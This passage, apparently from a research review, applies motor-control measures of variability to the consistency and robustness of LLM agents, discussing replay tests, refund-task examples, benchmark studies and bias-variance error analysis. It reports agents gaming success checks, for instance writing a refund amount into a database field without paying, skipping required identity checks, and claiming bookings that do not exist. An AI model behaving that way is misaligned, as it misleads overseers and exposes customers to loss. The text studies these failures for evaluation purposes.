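Goal-preserving variation can arise in two ways. An agent may vary only in things that have no effect on the result, such as its greeting. Or it may vary in things that do affect the result but adjust one choice to compensate for another, as people do in the two-finger task. The entropy split does not distinguish these cases.

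Motor researchers test whether joints compensate for one another by shuffling joint movements between throws. In *Consistent Hand Dynamics Are Achieved by Controlling Variabilities Among Joint Movements*, Matsuo, Jinji and colleagues (2020) recorded twelve skilled baseball pitchers and selected ten accurate fastballs from each. Using a method developed by Müller and Sternad, they built artificial throws by combining the wrist movement from one throw with the elbow movement from another, and so on. Each joint kept the same average and spread, but its movements were no longer matched to those of the other joints. The hand's direction at release varied more in the artificial throws than in the real ones, so the pitchers' joints had been compensating for one another.

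The same test works on an agent's choices. Suppose an agent fills in a shipping form for a parcel that weighs 5 kilograms, or about 11 pounds. The form has one field for the unit and another for the number. The agent enters "kilograms" and "5" in half of its runs and "pounds" and "11" in the other half, so every form is correct.

The analyst now builds new forms by drawing the unit from one randomly chosen run and the number from another. Four combinations are equally likely: 5 kilograms, 11 pounds, 5 pounds and 11 kilograms. Only the first two are correct, so success drops from 100 to 50 per cent, although each field varies exactly as before. The analyst can infer from the drop that the agent had matched the number to the unit.

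If the agent also varies its greeting, shuffling the greetings while keeping each unit with its own number leaves success at 100 per cent. Matsuo and colleagues used this kind of partial shuffle to compare parts of the body, and found that keeping the front leg's movements together preserved more of the hand's steadiness than keeping the throwing arm's movements together.

The size of the drop depends on how much the agent varies. If it chooses kilograms in 90 per cent of runs, a random unit and a random number match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so success falls only to 82 per cent. If it always chooses kilograms, success does not fall, even if the agent could also convert correctly to pounds. The test can detect only compensation that the agent used in the recorded runs.

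It also does not show where the compensation took place. A form that converts the number automatically when someone changes the unit would produce the same drop. The analyst would have to check whether the agent or the form changed the number.

Shuffling and the uncontrolled manifold method often agree but are not the same test. Verrel (2011) points out in *A formal and data-based comparison of measures of motor-equivalent covariation* that a high variance ratio can come from compensation or from variation concentrated in joints with little effect on the task. The two methods' measures of compensation correlated above 0.7 on real and simulated pointing movements. An analysis of traces likewise needs both the entropy split, to measure how much harmless variety there is, and the shuffle, to find out whether any of it depends on matching choices.

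### Replaying a run

The correct combinations are obvious for the shipping form, but in most agent tasks the analyst has to carry out the recombined choices to see which ones work. The analyst can replay all the choices to the end, which tests the combination itself, or change one choice and let the agent continue, which also gives the agent a chance to notice the mismatch and correct it. The second method is closer to a disturbance experiment. An agent that sees "pounds" already on the form and then enters 11 is responding to the unit, not just repeating a familiar pair.

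Either version needs an environment that can be restored to an earlier state. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built one that simulates the back office of an online shop, with customers, orders, refunds and stock. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and the success check compares refunds to the cent. To return to an earlier step, the program repeats every recorded action from the start and confirms that each response matches the recording exactly. It then replaces one action, and the same agent continues from there five times.

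The continuation may succeed only because the agent gets another try. Canale and Soulis therefore put the agent's original action back at the same step and let the agent continue five times from there. They subtract the success rate of these continuations from the success rate after the replacement. A recombination test needs the same comparison, in which each run's own choices go through the same procedure. Matsuo and colleagues did this for the pitchers by rebuilding each throw from its own joint angles.

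The precaution matters in practice. Canale and Soulis replayed 143 runs to find cases with stable results. They kept failed runs that succeeded in at most one of five replays, and successful runs that succeeded again in at least four of five. This excluded 40 of the 143 runs.

Real services are harder to restore. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) lists what a replay has to recover, including the state of the environment, the running program's random numbers and open connections, and the history the agent can see. It notes that REFLECT, an existing replay method, does not measure how faithful its replays are or specify how it restores the earlier state. *Planarian* (2026) points out that a saved copy of a local machine does not include the state of remote services. For instance, restoring a shop's database would not undo a payment the bank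 had already made. An analyst who ignored this might blame a recombined choice for a failure caused by the leftover payment.

### One run under three goals

So far, the success check has served as a proxy for the goal. The shop's rules and the customer's wishes are also goals, and judging the same runs against them can produce a different split.

Suppose the check passes every run in which the shop refunds 40 dollars for the order. The shop also told the agent to confirm who is asking before it sends a refund. The customer's old card no longer works, so they want the money on a new card. In one run, the agent sends 40 dollars to the new card without confirming who is asking.

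This run differs from a flawless one only in the missing identity check. The difference is goal-preserving under the success check, because the amount is right, but goal-violating under the instruction. It is also goal-preserving under the customer's intention, since the money arrived where the customer wanted it. The shop still has a good reason for its rule, because without the identity check a thief who asked for the refund on a new card would have received the money too.

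The effect on the split is large. Suppose that in ten such runs the agent takes three routes, and every run refunds 40 dollars.

| Route | Runs | Passes the check | Follows the instruction | Meets the customer's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms identity, pays to new card | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skips identity check, pays to new card | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confirms identity, pays to old card | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

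The path entropy is 1.52 bits whichever goal the analyst chooses, but its division changes.

| Goal | Success rate | H(outcome) | H(path given outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success check | 100% | 0 | 1.52 |
| Instruction | 60% | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Customer's intention | 80% | 0.72 | 0.80 |

With the success check as the goal, all the variation looks harmless. Yet only four of the ten runs satisfy all three goals.

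An agent can also exploit the check. If the check reads a database field called "amount refunded", the agent could write 40 in that field without paying the customer, and the trace would still belong to the check's goal-equivalent set.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often passing runs contain a violation. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores runs by the state of the database. An agent that changes the right records can therefore pass even if it skips a required authorisation or misinforms the customer.

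Cao and colleagues ran three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) four times on each task. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27 to 78 per cent of the successful runs contained at least one violation, such as breaking the company's policy, misstating it, or ignoring what the customer had asked for. The models passed 18 to 58 per cent of tasks in all four runs, but this fell to 2 to 24 per cent when all four runs also had to be free of violations.

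The exact percentages are open to question because GPT-5 judged the violations and was also one of the models tested, though the researchers examined 131 cases by hand. They also found faults in the benchmark, including tasks that omit legitimate solutions and successes that happened only because of quirks in the simulated customer. A check can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient. If it rejects a legitimate route, that route would count as goal-violating variation even though the customer would have no complaint.

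*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers the opposite mismatch, such as when an agent reports a flight booking that isn't in the database. Judging runs by the final message would put these traces in the goal-equivalent set, while the benchmark's check would exclude them.

An analyst who uses a stricter check still has to choose the goal. They can add a rule about identity checks fairly easily because the trace records them. It is harder to write down what the customer wanted, and the agent may have learned it only from a remark halfway through the conversation.

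### Which differences count as different

The entropy split also depends on which traces count as the same path. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) distinguishes three layers in which runs can differ: the sequence of tools, their arguments, and the wording of the final response. For the ten refund runs that used routes A, B and C, the split is different at each layer.

If differences in wording count, probably no two traces are identical. Ten different traces have an entropy of 3.32 bits, of which 0.72 is outcome entropy and 2.60 is goal-preserving. If only the tools and arguments count, the outcome entropy is still 0.72 bits, but the goal-preserving part is 0.80, as before. The finer description increases only the goal-preserving part, much as a change of units altered the variance ratio of the two fingers more than the variance of their total. Comparisons between agents are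 therefore safer when they use the outcome entropy. The goal-preserving part is comparable only if the analyst describes all the traces in the same way.

If a path is defined only by its sequence of tools, routes A and C become the same path (customer, then order, then payment). This path leads to the right refund in four runs and the wrong one in two. The path no longer determines the outcome, so the two terms of the split no longer add up to the path entropy.

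In Arigbabu's artificial traces, one agent always followed the same two recorded steps, so its path entropy was zero, but it succeeded in only 39 per cent of its runs. Some of the variation in success may come from differences between the six tasks, but the recorded steps did not include whatever decided the result. In the six real runs, two agents built with different software had identical path entropies because Arigbabu had translated both agents' traces into the same standard list of planning steps.

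An analyst could describe traces at the coarsest level that still separates right runs from wrong ones, but that level depends on the task. Across 1,140 traces from six models, Yagubyan found that agents whose tool sequences varied more tended to succeed less often, while variation in arguments had no clear relation to success. Many of the arguments differed only in details such as the phrasing of a search. This average result is useful, but ignoring arguments would be a poor rule for refunds, where the amount is an argument and a single wrong digit makes the run wrong.

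Measures of path similarity have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues and Yagubyan both count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, then divide by the length of the longer sequence. Swapping the two lookups takes two edits out of three steps, so routes A and B have a similarity of one third. Routes A and C have a similarity of 1, despite the wrong payment. Rabanser and colleagues also average path agreement into an overall reliability score, so an agent that uses two good routes scores lower than an agent that uses one. They acknowledge that consistent paths may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, and say that users can leave path agreement out of the score.

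#### Recursive Semantic Divergence

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare actions by their meaning instead of their form. They start two independent runs from the same interaction history, which is everything the agent has done and seen so far. Because the histories match, the first difference between the runs comes from the agent's choice and not from earlier events.

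A language model then compares the two runs step by step. It gives a pair of actions a distance d of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The divergence from a history s is the expected sum of these distances, with less weight on later steps:

U(s, s) = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

The researchers set γ to 0.8, so each step counts 80 per cent as much as the one before. An agent whose repeated runs always take equivalent actions has a divergence of 0. If the divergence is 0.1, two independent next actions contradict each other at most 10 per cent of the time, and at least 80 per cent of the agent's choices at that point fall into one group of equivalent actions. Both guarantees depend on the language model judging equivalence correctly.

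Measuring the divergence directly would take many runs from every history, so Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the history alone. They then used low predicted divergence as a reward to further train four small Qwen models, each on two sets of tasks.

The researchers ran each task eight times to see whether the models had become more consistent. They measured how quickly the agent made progress and divided the standard deviation of this speed by its average. This ratio fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and task set. The largest drop was about half, from 0.90 to 0.44. Average final progress rose in all eight combinations.

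In the eighth combination, the relative variation rose by 14 per cent. The researchers traced this to one task on which average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The standard deviation also fell, from 0.518 to 0.354, but by a smaller proportion. The agent had become more uniform on that task largely by failing more often, and Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish consistent failure from consistent success. They also measured the divergence itself for one of the larger models, and found that it had dropped by about half on one set of tasks but had not changed on the other. The results are encouraging but imprecise, because each set had only eight test tasks for the older models.

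The measure also counts harmless reordering as disagreement. In the researchers' example, one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books the flight and then the hotel, and both end with the same confirmation. Because the method pairs actions by step number, it counts the first two pairs as contradictions. The language model did this consistently, labelling all 695 sampled pairs of calls to different tools as contradictory.

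The same scoring ranks the differences between refund routes in the wrong order. Routes A and B differ in both lookups and agree on the payment, which gives 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. Routes A and C differ only in the payment, which gives 0 + 0 + 0.64 = 0.64. The harmless swap scores almost three times as high as the wrong refund, so training an agent to lower this score would push it harder to give up a good second route than to pay the right amount.

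## Robust competence, fixed routines and brittle behaviour

An agent that can reach its goal by several routes seems safer than one that always takes the same route, since any single route may fail. This suggests that testers could recognise robust competence from repeated runs. A robustly competent agent would vary its behaviour freely where the goal allows it and very little where it does not, while a brittle agent would succeed by repeating a single routine. If this were true, testers could learn how an agent copes with trouble by watching it when nothing goes wrong.

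The minimal intervention principle gives the claim some support, because a controller that doesn't correct harmless deviations will show a lot of goal-preserving variation. But each combination of the two kinds of variation has at least one other explanation. Low goal-violating variation means only that the outcome is steady, so the first two rows of the table apply only if that outcome is the right one.

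| Goal-preserving variation | Goal-violating variation | Plausible reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The system has several working routes and uses them | The variety is in details that don't matter, or all the routes depend on the same thing |
| Low | Low | The system has one routine and would fail without it | The system prefers one route but could use others, or the task allows only one |
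| High | High | The system has not mastered the task and is still searching | The task is hard or vague, or the success check rejects some valid routes |
| Low | High | The system follows a fixed procedure that often goes wrong at one step | The surroundings change between runs, or the analyst recorded too little detail to see the differences |

The ten invented refund runs illustrate the problem with the first row. The two correct routes each open both records, so neither would work if the customer database went down, even though using two routes looks flexible.

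Two agents illustrate the second row. One can find an order only through the customer record, while the other also always starts there but could search by order number if it had to. As long as the database works, their traces are identical, so no analysis of those traces could show which agent is brittle.

### What practice does to movement

Studies of people practising a movement are a useful check on the claim, because researchers can watch competence develop. In *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* (Osu, Morishige and colleagues, 2015), seventeen people moved one hand through two or three intermediate targets to a final one within a time limit. Each person practised three of the task's six versions until they had succeeded 50 times at each, which took about 100 to 350 attempts on average, depending on the version.

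The goal restricts the hand's position at the targets but not its path between them. Early in practice, the paths varied more between the targets than at them, as the minimal intervention principle predicts. This difference then shrank in all six versions, and the drop was statistically significant in five. The spread at the targets did not change significantly, but it fell at some points between them, so people were reducing variation that had never caused them to miss.

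Osu and colleagues suggest that people use the early attempts to search for a good path, settle on one, and then correct deviations from it only when necessary. They accept that a controller without a planned path could produce the same change if it gave more weight to saving effort as practice went on, since this would draw all the attempts towards the path that takes the least effort. On either explanation, low goal-preserving variation came with skill. Nobody moved a target or pushed an arm during the experiment, so it does not show whether the practised movements were also brittle.

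A second analysis compared where the hand was at each moment and found that variation depended mostly on speed. A hand that is 10 milliseconds late will be 5 millimetres behind when it moves at 50 centimetres per second, but only 1 millimetre behind at 10 centimetres per second. In two versions of the task, the hand was slowest between targets, and its position varied least there. An observer who assumed that the steadiest points were the goals would have put the targets in the wrong places.

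The pendulum experiment by Catenacci Volpi and colleagues seems to support the opposite view, because better balancing correlated with more varied key presses. Those correlations combined easy and hard pendulums, so a comparison of two people on the same pendulum is more informative. While the pendulum was nearly upright, the more skilled person pressed the keys often and with varied timing, and the less skilled person pressed them much less. However, the researchers selected these two people as illustrations. The variety is also partly a result of success, because an upright pendulum needs constant small adjustments and anyone who keeps it up for longer will make more of them.

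The two experiments are compatible because the tasks differ in how much the circumstances repeat. The targets in the reaching task did not move, so a path that worked once would work again. A pendulum about to fall left needs a different response from one about to fall right, so someone who repeated a fixed sequence of key presses would let it fall.

A third experiment directly separated the variance in joint movement that affected a cursor's position from the variance that didn't. In *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, 36 people learned to steer the cursor with 20 finger joints. The cursor's position has two coordinates, so the joints could vary in 18 dimensions without moving it. One group practised targets in random order, another practised the movements it was currently worst at, and a third practised targets chosen by a computer model of the learner.

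Variability fell in all three groups from the first 180 trials to the next 180. In the early trials, the random-order group had the largest share of its variance along the goal-equivalent set. In the later trials, the group with the computer model had the largest share, and it had also learned fastest by the model's own estimates. This fits the idea that skill shifts variation to where it does no harm. But this result compares different groups, so it does not show that the share rose within any of them.

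Practice can leave people with a lot of goal-preserving variation or very little, so a tester should not treat a fixed routine as evidence of brittleness.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Before asking whether varied routes make an agent more or less reliable, a tester needs to measure how reliably it succeeds. Researchers commonly run an agent k times on each task and report one of two figures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If every run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

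pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Rabanser and colleagues add a measure of outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)² averaged over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task's value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

They give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. If approval is correct and 0.6 is the agent's true success probability, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent, and its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent. Its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

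Two agents can have the same success rate but very different scores on these measures. For example, a steady agent might always succeed at six tasks out of ten and always fail at the other four, while an erratic agent might have a 60 per cent chance of success at each of the ten.

| | Success rate | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
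| Erratic agent | 60% | 99% | 8% | 0.04 |

The erratic agent is more useful if someone can check five attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer might with five versions of a function. The steady agent is better for refunds that go out without review, because the shop can find out which four tasks it fails at and give those to a person.

Real agents usually fall between these extremes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, where GPT-4o succeeded in 60 per cent of single runs but passed only 25 per cent of tasks in all eight runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have passed 0.6⁸ of them, or less than 2 per cent, in all eight. So it must have been nearly certain to succeed at some tasks and much less likely at others.

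A stable average can hide much of this inconsistency. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of the same agent on the same 100 tasks, both at temperature zero. The success rate was 88 per cent in the first run and 91 per cent in the second, but 15 individual results changed. In the second run, the agent failed six tasks it had passed before and passed nine it had failed.

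The largest set of measurements comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant problems, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service cases from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low throughout, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. The newest models were not reliably better on both sets of tasks.

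The agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". They see this as a limitation in how agents plan, and that may be right for some tasks. But an agent that switched between the two correct refund routes would show the same pattern, because the routes open the same records in a different order. Varying the order is a weakness only if some orders lead to worse results.

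Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. If so, larger models may be losing points for variation that a robust agent should have, since the consistency score includes agreement between paths. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the larger models' different paths succeed equally often.

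### Varied routes and wrong answers

Two studies have measured both how much an agent's route varies across repeated runs and how often the agent is right. Both found that more varied routes were associated with more errors, which seems to count against the idea that goal-preserving variation is a sign of competence.

In the first, Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar or adding up the value of stock. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request, so any differences between runs came from the models. The sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, and the arguments 0.69, where 1 means identical. In combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of 0.90 or above, 90.2 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent in the rest.

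Part of this gap comes from how Yagubyan defined a correct run. The scoring rules list the tools each task requires. To arrange a meeting, for example, the agent must search the emails, look up the sender and then create the calendar entry. A run that books the right meeting without the lookup counts as wrong. Departing from the expected tools is therefore a failure by definition, even when it does no harm.

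Yagubyan regards variation in arguments as benign because similarity of arguments correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12), and the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). But this result does not show that the two are unrelated. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of about 75 combinations of model and task, and with a sample of that size the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.34. This range includes 0.32, the correlation that Yagubyan found between similarity of tool sequences and correctness and treated as important.

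Yagubyan also recommends a simple alarm that compares an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run, because 60 per cent of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. In the refund case, if the reference run opened the customer record first, the alarm would go off every time the agent opened the order first, although all those runs were correct. The evidence also concerns tasks on which runs differ a lot from one another, and does not show that an unusual run within one task is more likely to be wrong.

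Mehta used more runs and fewer kinds of action. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Each question required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the agent could only search for titles, open a passage or give its answer. Mehta counted the distinct action sequences in each set of ten runs, then compared questions that had at most two sequences with those that had four or more. The last two columns of the table give the difference between these groups in percentage points, first for all questions and then for the 132 easiest.

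| Model | Correct, at most 2 sequences | Correct, 4 or more | Gap, all questions | Gap, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 |

The gaps are much smaller among the easy questions because difficulty can cause both varied routes and wrong answers. Suppose an agent gets 90 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones right, whether or not its route varies. It takes a consistent route on 80 of 100 easy questions but only 20 of 100 hard ones. It then answers 80 of the 100 consistent-route questions correctly (0.9 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), but only 50 of the 100 varied-route questions (0.9 × 20 + 0.4 × 80). Accuracy differs by 30 percentage points between the two groups, even though varying the route has no effect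 on it.

Difficulty does not seem to fully explain why more varied routes go with lower accuracy. After adjusting for it, Mehta still found this pattern in three of the four models, with correlations of −0.49 for Gemini and −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama. For Claude, the correlation was practically zero. The adjustment may even be too strong, because Mehta measured a question's difficulty by the average score of all four models, including the one under test. Adjusting for difficulty therefore also removes some of the differences in that model's own accuracy.

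On the 36 hardest questions, models that took consistent routes usually gave wrong answers. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model took at most two routes to a hard question, the scoring marked its most common answer as wrong. Roughly 30 per cent of those 52 answers were correct but in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", and the rest were wrong.

Run length is another shared influence. For all four models, runs with more steps had more varied sequences, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74. This is partly automatic because each extra step is another chance for two runs to differ. An agent that has to search again to answer a question will therefore look inconsistent even if each search is sensible.

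A better way to find out whether varied routes cause errors is to reduce the variety and see whether accuracy improves. Mehta did this by lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero on 20 questions. The average number of different sequences in five runs fell from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude, from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini and from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama, while the accuracy of all three stayed the same. GPT-5 became slightly less varied and slightly less accurate. In a separate test, however, the older GPT-4o gained nine points in accuracy. The result is tentative because there were only 20 questions, but it suggests that making an agent more repetitive does not generally make it more accurate.

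The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, and newer generations have since replaced them, so the gaps may now be a different size. The problem of difficulty would affect a study of newer models in the same way.

### Blocking the usual route

Ordinary runs cannot show whether an agent has only one route or prefers one but could use another. A tester can find out by blocking the usual route, much as the experimenters stretched a rubber band across the pistol shooters' elbows.

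The tester runs the agent many times under normal conditions to find its usual route. After making sure that another acceptable route would still work, they remove something the usual route depends on, such as the customer database. They then run the agent again to see whether it reaches the goal. If the agent fails, the tester can give it step-by-step directions for a remaining route. An agent that succeeds with these directions could carry out that route but did not find it.

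The kind of obstacle matters a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues made their agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, for example by timing out or returning an error. Most models still scored close to the maximum. But this mainly tests persistence. If failures are independent, a call and its retry will both fail only 4 per cent of the time, so the agent rarely needs a different approach.

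*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up obstacles that an agent cannot overcome by trying again. Its 327 tasks take place in a simulated shop with 1,665 tools, and even the shortest solution needs at least five different tools. The agent cannot see the whole list, so it has to search for tools by describing what it needs. In the harder versions, the benchmark replaces some of the tools on working routes but always leaves at least one complete route open.

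The replacements come in three forms. For example, if the blocked tool looks up a refund's status, its replacement may return an error message, return a nonsensical status such as "tuna", or look up the order's status instead. Agents were especially vulnerable when the replacement returned no explicit error.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 per cent of the tasks with no tools blocked, about 30 per cent when only one route remained, and 11.4 per cent when that route was the longest one. This is strong evidence that the agent often fails when it has to change its plan, but not all of the drop is due to brittleness, because a longer route offers more chances for ordinary mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete five steps in 77 per cent of runs and ten steps in 60 per cent, however flexible it is. Liu and colleagues also blocked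 the same tools for every model instead of identifying each model's preferred route.

Some of the failures may come from the scoring. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), which tested newer models on the same tasks, points out that the original rule fails any answer that includes the output of a replaced tool. GLM-5.3-Flash often gave the right answer and then mentioned the misleading values it had found, so the rule would have failed it for mentioning them. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash gave only the answer and would have passed. The paper therefore used a different rule, which requires the right answer and calls to all the tools on at least one valid route.

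This kind of problem is likely in any blocked-route test. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that many apparent agent failures come from faults in the tests, including scoring programs that reject valid alternative approaches. Blocking the usual route pushes agents towards the approaches that a scoring program's designers are least likely to have foreseen.

An evaluation that checks only the amount would also count a refund paid without the required identity check as a successful recovery. When no acceptable route remains, a competent agent stops and passes the case to a person.

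#### Training an agent to vary its route

None of these tests compares two agents that succeed equally often but differ in how much their routes vary. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) come close to this comparison in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*. They trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a household game in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to find and move objects. Both copies were rewarded for completing tasks, and one also received a bonus for variety. During training, the agent made several attempts at the same task, and each attempt earned more credit the more its set of visited locations differed from those of the other attempts.

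Putting a spray bottle in a cabinet is a task that illustrates the effect of the bonus. Both versions of the agent succeeded in all eight runs. The standard agent took the same route in seven of them, while an agent trained with a somewhat smaller bonus used three different routes.

Fu and colleagues then selected tasks they had confirmed could be solved in more than one way. They tested both agents under normal conditions, with some relevant locations unavailable, and with instructions to avoid certain locations.

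| | Normal conditions | Locations unavailable | Locations forbidden by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 99.2% | 77.9% | 77.1% |
| Agent trained for variety | 97.5% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

The agent trained for variety did slightly worse than the standard agent under normal conditions, but it lost 12 points when locations became unavailable, while the standard agent lost 21. This supports the idea that an agent with more goal-preserving variation is more robust. Both agents started from the same model, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the result.

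The same numbers also count against the simple claim that a repetitive agent is brittle. The standard agent was much more repetitive, yet it succeeded in 78 per cent of the runs with unavailable locations. Some of those locations may not have been on its usual route, but it probably had alternatives that it rarely used.

The experiment also does not show that variety in ordinary runs predicts robustness in agents without this training. The bonus made the agent practise many routes, and that practice may have helped more than the habit of varying them. To test the prediction in other agents, a tester would have to measure the variety first and then block the routes. The evidence so far comes from one small model in one game.

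#### Rewording the task

A brittle agent's success can depend on incidental details as well as on a particular route, and the wording of the request is the easiest detail to change. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". They then divided the agents' accuracy on the paraphrases by their accuracy on the original wording. Most of the leading models were nearly as accurate on the paraphrased customer-service tasks, but several were much less accurate on the paraphrased general assistant problems.

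The researchers suggest that the customer-service setting protects the agents from small misreadings, since even a slightly misread request leads to one of a few possible actions. On the open web, an agent that reads a question differently may start with a different search and move further from the answer at every step. If so, an agent that seems robust to changes in wording in one setting may be brittle in another.

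A ratio of average accuracies can also miss changes in individual tasks. If an agent passes six tasks out of ten with the original wording and a different set of six with the paraphrase, the ratio is 1, the best possible score. Counting the tasks whose result changed would reveal the difference, but some results change even when the wording stays the same, as 15 out of 100 did in the two runs at temperature zero. The tester therefore also needs to rerun the original wording. If 15 results change when the agent receives the same request again and 17 change with a paraphrase, the wording has made little difference.

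## Consistent error and scattered error

An agent can make the same mistake in every run or a different one each time. Statisticians distinguish these kinds of error as bias, the gap between the average result and the right one, and variance, the spread of results around their average. This distinction is easy to confuse with the motor-control split, which divides variation by whether it preserves the goal.

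Suppose two agents each handle the 40-dollar shoe refund four times.

| Agent | Refunds | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refunds 48 | 48, 48, 48, 48 | 48 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Refunds 32 or 48 | 32, 48, 32, 48 | 40 | 0 | 64 | 64 |

Both agents are off by 8 dollars in every run. Mean squared error equals bias² plus variance. The agent that always refunds 48 dollars has zero variance, so its error comes entirely from bias.

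Now suppose this agent opens the customer record first in two of its runs and the order first in the other two. The table stays the same, because it uses only the amount refunded.

The bias-variance split and the motor-control split both include variation in the outcome. The bias-variance split also includes the constant miss, while the motor-control split also includes variation in route that doesn't change the outcome. The motor-control split usually omits the constant miss because it measures each run's deviation from the average run.

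### How the Hot Mess study measured errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used bias and variance to study how AI systems fail. In their view, a model that steadily pursues an unintended goal will produce the same wrong outcome each time, which is bias, while a "hot mess" model, whose actions further no goal, will produce variance. The phrase comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. His essay relied on the opinions of 15 people, who judged more intelligent animals, people, organisations and models to be less coherent, whereas the 2026 study used measurements.

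Its main measure is error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variances over all questions) / (sum of errors over all questions)

A value of 0 means every error is the same each time, and a value of 1 means none of the error is systematic. Because error-incoherence is variance as a share of squared error, it can rise while the number of errors falls. In the five original finger-force runs, the totals average exactly 10 newtons, so the squared error of 0.1 is entirely variance and error-incoherence is 1. When the left finger presses one newton harder in every run, the squared error grows to 1.1 but the variance stays at 0.1, so error-incoherence drops to 0.09.

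Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and sampled it at least 30 times per question. On the multiple-choice tests, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and sampled each three times, so part of the variance there comes from differences between the prompts.

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about how a model would behave in situations such as being disconnected, and fixing 500 real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). For multiple-choice answers, the main version of the measure replaces squared distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

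A bug fix has no number to average, so the researchers used unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the code. Each run becomes a list with a 1 for every test passed and a 0 for every test failed, and the target is a list of ones. Suppose two runs each face four tests, and one fails only test 3 while the other fails only test 4. Each run has an error of 1/4. The average list is (1, 1, ½, ½), which gives a bias² of (¼ + ¼)/4 = 1/8. The other 1/8 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.5. If both runs had failed only test 4, error-incoherence would be 0.

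Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a test failed in one run would pass in another. If a test passes in a share p of runs, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so variance divided by error is p.

### Length, size and averaging

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rose with length in every setting. It was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer and on software bugs where they took more actions.

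Longer questions are also harder, so Hägele and colleagues made a second comparison within each question. They split the samples at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the cause. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a short argument may support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can support more. The trend would then come from the questions rather than the models. That could well explain the multiple-choice results, but it explains the software bug results less easily, since those tasks have no answer options.

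Length itself is probably not the cause. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that makes models think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may instead be a sign that the model is already having difficulty.

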